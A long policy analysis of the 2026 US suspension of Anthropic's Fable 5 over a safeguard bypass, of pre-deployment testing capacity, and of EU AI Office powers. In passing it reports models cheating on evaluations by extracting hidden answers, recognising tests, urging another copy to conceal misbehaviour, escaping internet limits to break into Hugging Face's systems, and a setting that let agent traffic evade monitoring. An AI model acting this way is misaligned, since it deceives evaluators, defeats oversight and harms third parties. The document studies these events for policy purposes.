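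The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department still had licensing powers under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order and long before any framework existed. Both were the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch it had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model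 days before it went offline. Neither Anthropic nor Transformer says how long CAISI had to test it.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on Thursday that users might be able to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarizes Politico's reporting. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

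Anthropic and the administration describe Friday differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's account. He said that a credible partner had demonstrated the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused. Sacks also denied any connection with Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and said the government had acted reluctantly, Fortune (2026) reported.

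Politico's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), helps reconcile the two versions. It reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials could have taken Amodei's request as a refusal, while he may have thought he was asking to see the evidence.

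A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico named seven officials who weighed in at first, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, but nobody from CAISI. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the shutdown.

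### What the officials knew about the bypass

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to point out flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic accepted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method got past its safeguards, so the dispute was over how much this mattered. Sacks spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon", and officials told Fortune (2026) much the same in milder words. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking a model to read code and fix its mistakes, which security staff do every day.

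A White House official told Politico that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". The NSA can certainly judge whether a piece of attack code works, but proof that the bypass worked would not show how dangerous it was. To judge the danger, a tester has to compare Fable with the tools an attacker could already get.

Anthropic made this comparison and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test. Anthropic had already checked GPT-5.5 by the evening of the shutdown. If the results are right, attackers could still get the same help with the flaws in Amazon's report from other models after Fable was blocked.

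This is a weaker answer to the broader worry that the same prompts might have worked on harder targets, where Haiku would fail and a model with Mythos's abilities would not. A government tester could have checked by using the bypass on Fable and seeing how far it got against something like AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a commercial interest in saying so because a very expensive product was offline at the time. Three days before the shutdown, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public could not get a second opinion there.

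CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the improved safeguards, and Anthropic reported that the researchers praised both. If Anthropic summarised their view fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the White House had just called inadequate.

Officials may also have underestimated how common such bypasses are. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a single kind of behaviour. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, attackers made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by every developer. The administration could reasonably reply that a narrow jailbreak matters more in a model as good at hacking as Mythos, but it needed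 evidence of what the jailbreak could make the model do.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

Export controls normally govern goods and technology leaving the country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips to China, but never one this broad.

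Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible at first sight, though he wrote before the letter became public. He thought the rules fit a model's weights best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable over the internet. He added that a control on the weights alone would still affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

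After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners and did not explain what military use Fable allowed. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Both the rule and the statute apply only if using a model counts as an export. The regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but the department has said that potential access is not enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

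The essay suggests that the department's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Concern about China does seem to have played a part, since Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* mentions distillation. But distillation would be a reason to keep Chinese users off Fable permanently. The government instead lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards against hacking, which would hardly help prevent distillation.

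The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* raised a more practical objection, that export controls rely on physical chokepoints and serial numbers that officials can track, and software has neither. The power the government used let it act within hours but was designed for a different purpose. It did not require anyone to test a model or show that blocking it would make people safer.

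### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick described his department's role much as a licensing agency would, writing that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

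Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it says this blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic made further promises to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's own engineers working beside the testers;
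- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- computing power and staff for joint research.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Noqta (2026), a small technology site, adds that Lutnick's letter reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. If so, the approval was conditional and revocable, like a licence. Early access and free computing power are useful to a testing body with little money, but a regulator that relies on an applicant's engineers and computers for its tests will find it harder to contradict the applicant.

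It is unclear how much technical findings contributed to ending the suspension. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) says teams in Lutnick's department led the technical discussions. Bessent and Wiles had also been pressing the department to reopen access, according to Transformer. The decision to shut down the models took about a day, while the review of the evidence took more than two weeks.

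### GPT-5.6

Much less public information is available about the government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that by 1 July the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes this as a government decision to restrict access. Later in July, Transformer reported that the administration had delayed the model and then approved it, but did not identify a legal power, technical finding or condition behind either step. CAISI again played only a peripheral role.

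The administration appears to have relied on a request to OpenAI. A competitor had just lost its two best models for refusing one, so OpenAI was probably under considerable pressure to comply. The June order offered developers a voluntary review, but its framework was still a month from completion, and the benchmark for determining whether GPT-5.6 was covered may not have existed yet.

The government's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI invites suspicion. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. Just Security pointed out that the department could end the speculation by publishing the threat, the remedy and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. The difference could have an innocent explanation,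 since OpenAI seems to have agreed to a limited release and Anthropic had not agreed to withdraw Fable. But without published reasons, outsiders can't test whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework on time and met with the industry on 4 August to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that developers had not seen the details of the final version before the meeting. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

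The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reported in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that only developers and researchers who need them would see the criteria for covered models and the testing method. An official explained that the government would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, and CBS News (2026) noted that nobody was required to report which companies took part or what the tests found. In October outside experts were still asking for the criteria, and there is no sign that the White House has released the framework since.

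Developers seem to be using the review. According to CBS News, Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI did. This doesn't show what the testers did with a model, or whether a bad result would have delayed it.

Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists complained that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider qualified to catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already hold clearances and work for the agencies concerned, and their contracts restrict outside work, so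 they do not depend on developers' money. The checks would add a step to a review that can last at most 30 days, but they would give the NSA access to specialists without having to recruit them.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was putting off its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, explains that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January so that it had time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Some headlines suggested instead that a finished model had failed a safety check, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. A CNN story on Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models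 and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next one.

Both accounts describe the delay as Anthropic's own decision, and neither mentions a government body taking part. In one reorganisation, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, about as many people as AISI's entire technical staff.

Amodei used the announcement to call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He wanted regulators to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases. He had also supported a power to block releases in June, days before the government used one on Anthropic, but only if it rested on third-party assessment and had protections against political favouritism.

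### Too little expertise, or no duty to use it

Some evidence suggests that the government lacked expertise. CAISI had tested Fable, yet Amazon reported the bypass two days after release. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks said, the government's testers had missed something important. The officials who made the decision were mostly political appointees and economic policymakers, and the public evidence suggests they treated a successful bypass as if it were a measurement of danger.

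But better-funded testers than CAISI, including AISI, had also attacked Fable before its release, and a narrow bypass is eventually found in every model. The government had people who could have judged this bypass. CAISI's specialists and the NSA's hackers could probably have repeated Anthropic's comparison with older models over a weekend, since Anthropic had begun it within hours.

The lack of a rule explains more of what happened on 12 June than CAISI's funding does. Nobody had to ask CAISI for a written assessment before Lutnick sent his letter, and Anthropic had no right to see the evidence or respond to it. Even with ten times the money, CAISI would have held its first meeting on the Monday, unless someone had decided to call Fall on the Thursday.

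A duty to consult experts would not have been enough, because the experts had no agreed standard to apply. Anthropic pointed out that companies and governments have no common way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. It proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much the user gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score low on gain over existing tools if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that criterion, and officials might weigh the four differently, but using the scale would require them to say where they disagreed.

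Administration officials can fairly reply to some of this that they thought anyone with an account could get help with a cyberattack, and that they could not be expected to wait two weeks for a report. A statute could let an agency suspend a model for a few days on thin evidence if the agency gave its reasons and a named body tested the model before the suspension ended. The June shutdown included a suspension and, eventually, tests, but it had no deadline, and the only published account of the test results came from Anthropic.

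## How long tests take when new models arrive every few weeks

The American framework lets officials examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release. In autumn 2026 the leading developers were releasing models about once a week. An agency with enough staff could examine several models at once, but outside testers have usually had much less than 30 days. Some of the best tests have also become too easy for new models within months.

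### The releases of 2026

The table lists the main launches from February to November 2026. The last column shows whether each model was its developer's strongest at the time, judging by the developers' descriptions.

| Date | Developer | Model | Developer's strongest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | Yes |
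| April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes |
| 30 June | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | No |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Yes |
| 9 July | xAI | Grok 4.5 | Yes |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Yes |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| 21 September | xAI | Grok 4.7 | Yes |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes |
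| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | No |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Yes |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | No |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Yes |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | No |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Yes (Astra) |
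| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | No |

Most of the later dates come from OpenAI's own list of releases, Anthropic's *Announcements* and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers. Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) and Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) give the dates for the two models from xAI, which the press now calls SpaceXAI. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5. The true pace was faster than the table shows, because the table leaves out smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and all models from Meta, which CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* lists among the companies releasing models rapidly.

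The table lists 13 launches on 12 dates from 1 September. The gaps between those dates range from 1 to 18 days and average 7. Five launches came within ten days in November. Anthropic replaced its strongest model after 21 days in September, and replaced the new one 48 days later.

Some of these launches would need much less testing than others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes them as more affordable models trained with methods similar to Astra's. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so one set of capability tests would cover each Fable and Mythos pair, although the agency would have to try to break both sets of safeguards.

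### How much time outside testers have had

Developers' system cards and evaluators' reports sometimes say how long outside tests took. miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table gives the reported times. METR tests mainly for autonomy, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time reported |
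|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
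| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. None of these tests lasted that long. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest. METR received the model four weeks before its release and spent three of them on the evaluation. Many system cards don't give a duration, so these cases may not be typical.

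Short testing windows have already left gaps in the evidence. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had used only simple software to help o3 and o4-mini work through tasks, and it expected higher scores with more effort to draw out the models' abilities.

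Government testers have not had more time than private ones. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it attacking the model, according to the system card. Both bodies relied on voluntary access, so the developer's launch date set their deadline.

### Why a good evaluation takes weeks

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what testers can do in different lengths of time. In one to three weeks they can write prompts, run public benchmarks and find the obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model, or repeat tests that went wrong. With 20 business days or more they can do all of these things and take enough samples to be confident in the results.

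Much of the work doesn't require the new model, so an agency could write the tasks, check that they work, and time human experts on them in advance. Suppose an agency wants ten new tasks that each take an expert 16 hours, and wants five experts to try each one. That is 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour working days. Ten experts could finish in two weeks, but the agency would have to find ten people who had the right skills and were free. If it started after a model arrived, it would use half of a four-week window on human timings alone.

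Testers can't begin elicitation until they have the model. They must learn which instructions and tools suit it, look at where it fails, and change the set-up until further changes stop helping. Repeated attempts can run side by side, so going from 10 attempts to 299 mainly requires more computing power. Someone also has to read the records to see whether a failure came from the model, the software around it or a refusal, and a long autonomous task can produce a very long record.

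How long testing takes depends partly on the danger being tested. Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge in cybersecurity is largely automatic, because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. A biology test that uses questions with known answers can also be quick, which may be how SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. If the test asks for a laboratory protocol, an expert may have to grade it. An uplift study is slower still, because the agency has to recruit participants. Autonomy tests involve the longest tasks, so timing people on them costs the most.

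Longer tests also require more supervision from the developer's staff and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change a lot in the 20 business days before release, so testers may examine a version quite different from the one the public gets.

### How many teams would have to work at once

The number of tests in progress is, on average, the number of launches a week multiplied by the weeks each test takes. The 13 launches from 1 September to 18 November, a period of 79 days, come to about 1.15 a week. If each test took six weeks, the agency would have about seven in progress at any time:

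1.15 × 6 ≈ 6.9

Suppose each test needs separate teams for cyber, biology and autonomy, with 12 people in each team, the upper figure Stein and colleagues gave for a single threat. The agency would need 21 teams, or 252 people. The table shows how that changes with the length of the test and the number of launches tested. The last row assumes the agency considered only three of the 13 launches to be large jumps in ability.

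| Launches that get a full test | Teams needed, four-week tests | Staff | Teams needed, six-week tests | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 14 | 168 | 21 | 252 |
| The 8 that were their developer's strongest | 9 | 108 | 13 | 156 |
| 3 large jumps | 4 | 48 | 5 | 60 |

AISI's 100 or so technical staff would make eight such teams. That is one too few to give even the strongest models a four-week test, and it would leave nobody to build new tests or do research. If only large jumps needed a full test, AISI would have people to spare, but it would still have to check that the other ten launches were not large jumps. Having three people per danger spend a week on each launch would add about eight staff to the number needed.

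These are averages, and launches come in clusters. Six of the 13 launches fell between 26 October and 18 November. Giving each a four-week test would have taken 18 teams at the busiest point, compared with the average of 14. An agency staffed for the average would have had to keep some developers waiting or test some models less thoroughly.

Twelve people may be too many for a routine test. Six experienced people with finished tests could probably evaluate a cheaper version of a familiar model. But the calculation leaves out the people who build the tests, and they are needed permanently because tests become less useful over time.

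### How tests wear out

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is a time horizon like AISI's, but it uses a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, explains that METR's tests stopped giving reliable measurements above 16 hours because the strongest models could do nearly all the long tasks in the set. At that point, the scores hardly distinguish a good model from a better one.

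The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how uncertain the measure had become. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, which is more than many testers get. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

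The result depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting the cheating as success gave over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

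METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not allow fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but METR had to rely partly on the developer's results because its own test no longer worked. An agency in the same position would again have to judge the applicant's tests.

METR took months to replace its measure. It published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Three of the year's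 main developers had released new top models in the fortnight before the update.

Hacking tests have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write working attacks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Once a model gets full marks, the test can't show whether the next one is more dangerous. Scores also depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra got 62.7 per cent when the test software deleted its reasoning after each move and 99.9 per cent when the software kept the reasoning.

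Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the bigger error is the opposite one, overstating what models can do. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and he says data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. If he is right, an agency that relied on such a measure could delay models that were less capable than they looked. The error matters less for hacking, where an attacker can tolerate many failures.

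Some models also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this. It warned that a later model that seemed much better behaved might have learned to avoid detection, and that testers cannot find out before release without deep access to the developer's systems. Apollo had a similar worry about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency can replace a hacking test that has become too easy with a harder one, but a harder test of behaviour doesn't help if the model knows it is being tested.

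### Why the release date is a poor trigger

A licence required only at release would come late. METR warned in its GPT-5 report, as AISI has, that some of the main threats can arise before a model is public. In November, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that a team of agents running an earlier version of Fable 5.2 had moved a critical production service to another programming language. The agents did this work before the release that would have triggered a test.

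Models have also done harm during internal testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got round limits on their internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside review tied to a planned release can also miss a model that the developer abandons. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems less than two months before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). If a licence were required only for release, OpenAI might never have applied for one for GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that most needed examining.

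The public may never use the strongest models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses a November study in which METR had deep access to Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and the faster trend was clear only when METR included unreleased models. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

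It can be hard to tell when a model has been released. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon as "our next frontier model" on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), gave a preview to cyber defenders, and made the model generally available on 10 November. A statute would have to specify which of these events counted as the release. If only general availability counted, a company could supply hundreds of customers under a "preview" without a licence.

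A model's abilities can also grow after release, as users find better prompts and build better tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that treats six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation as a reason for comprehensive testing. The policy also leaves a margin for improvements others might make, though it describes these as very difficult to estimate. Retesting each licensed model once would double the number of tests in the staffing calculation.

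### Whether an agency could keep pace

A sceptic could use these facts to make a strong case that a licence would either delay every product or certify models that the agency barely understood. The agency needs four to six weeks to test a model that its developer may replace in seven. The best models may have outgrown a good test by the time the agency has built it, and the company may have used its model internally for months before applying.

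That case is convincing if the agency first sees a model when the developer is ready to sell it. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators continuing access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, much as inspectors already work inside banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. Evaluators could test saved versions of a model while training continued, so the work need not delay a release. At first, they might give the developer tests to run. The agency would need a permanent team for each developer as well as, or partly instead of, a new team for each launch. Permanent teams of ten at each of the five companies would require 50 people.

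Outside evaluators have little experience of working inside AI companies so far. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. Changing one setting let an agent's traffic avoid the monitoring completely. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, after planning for two. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, but without a law they could change their minds.

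Testing only large jumps would save the most staff, as the calculation shows. Charnock and colleagues' paper on access similarly suggests basic access for minor updates and much deeper access for big advances. But jumps can be hard to recognise. A cheaper model may be clearly weaker, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) says that Sonnet 5 was much worse at hacking than Anthropic's Opus models. But OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the far cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to TecAdmin. A rule based on price, name or version number would have missed Sol, so the agency would need to run a quick test on every model and have the power to order a full test.

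Software already runs the attempts and scores many of them, but judgement is harder to automate. In METR's November update, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR and Redwood also had to leave much of the analysis at OpenAI to AI agents that were often unreliable, because the incident was too big for a few people to read through. Automation will probably let an agency's team run more tests, but not yet reduce the number of experts it needs to write them and interpret the results.

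The law could also bar developers from releasing a model until the agency had decided. The review period would start when the developer had supplied the right checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the training records, and it would restart if the developer changed the checkpoint. The bill from Gottheimer and Lawler would instead let a company release its model if the NSA missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Drug regulators also have review deadlines, but a drug can't go on sale just because the regulator missed one.

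A rule that made developers wait six weeks would delay each model by at most six weeks if the agency had enough teams, and by less if testing began during training. It would not reduce the number of models released in a year, because developers could work on the next model while they waited. With too few teams, a queue would form and grow for as long as developers applied faster than the agency could decide. With 13 launches in 79 days, an agency that could run only three six-week tests at once would finish between five and six and fall behind by about seven. Foreign developers that didn't sell in the country would not have to wait. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, during the American companies' busiest ten days of the autumn.

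## The EU AI Office: legal powers and the staff to use them

The European Union avoids this queue because its law lets developers release a model without waiting for anyone to test it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers to investigate models and take them off the market. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office, which it set up the same year. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand things that AISI and CAISI can only request, but it seems to have fewer specialists than AISI.

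### What the Office can demand

The AI Office's powers cover developers of general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Office would normally start with documents. Article 91 of the Act lets officials ask a developer for the technical records it must keep by law, and for any other information they need to check compliance. The developer has to supply these by a set date.

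If the documents are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access officials can demand. It can extend to the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and tools for changing its state while it runs, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. A developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see what they ask the model.

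If a developer's researchers work with a version of a model that never refuses, the Office could presumably demand that version too, whereas AISI has to negotiate for such access.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The two sides may talk first, and if the developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

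Fines back up these powers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the ceiling as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculated that 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. He gave a lower ceiling, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for refusing to hand over information or a model. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* is probably right that the full 3 per cent ceiling covers such refusals and that the lower figure comes from a different article, on AI systems.

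### Release without approval

A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks itself. It can then release the model without waiting for a reply, whereas a licensing law would keep the model off the market until the agency acted. If the AI Office has too few staff, dangerous models may go unexamined. This is harder for outsiders to notice than the effects of understaffing at a licensing agency, which would be delays, or approvals by default if the law set a deadline.

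Because the duty to notify begins during development, the Office should learn about a model months before the public does, which is one advantage over a licence that applies only at release.

The July regulation gives the Commission its nearest equivalent to a licensing power. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding (one that holds unless someone rebuts it) that the developer has broken the Act. In a case like Fable's, officials would therefore have had to name a rule that Anthropic appeared to have broken. The duty to reduce large-scale risks is broad enough that they could probably have cited it, but someone would still have had to judge quickly how dangerous the bypass was.

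The Commission takes longer to impose an ordinary fine. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and the documents they mention, with business secrets removed, and allow at least 21 days for a reply, rights that Anthropic did not have in June.

### Planned and actual staff

In May 2024 the Commission planned to give the Office more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. A year after its launch the Office had just over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125, with another 35 to come by the end of the year.

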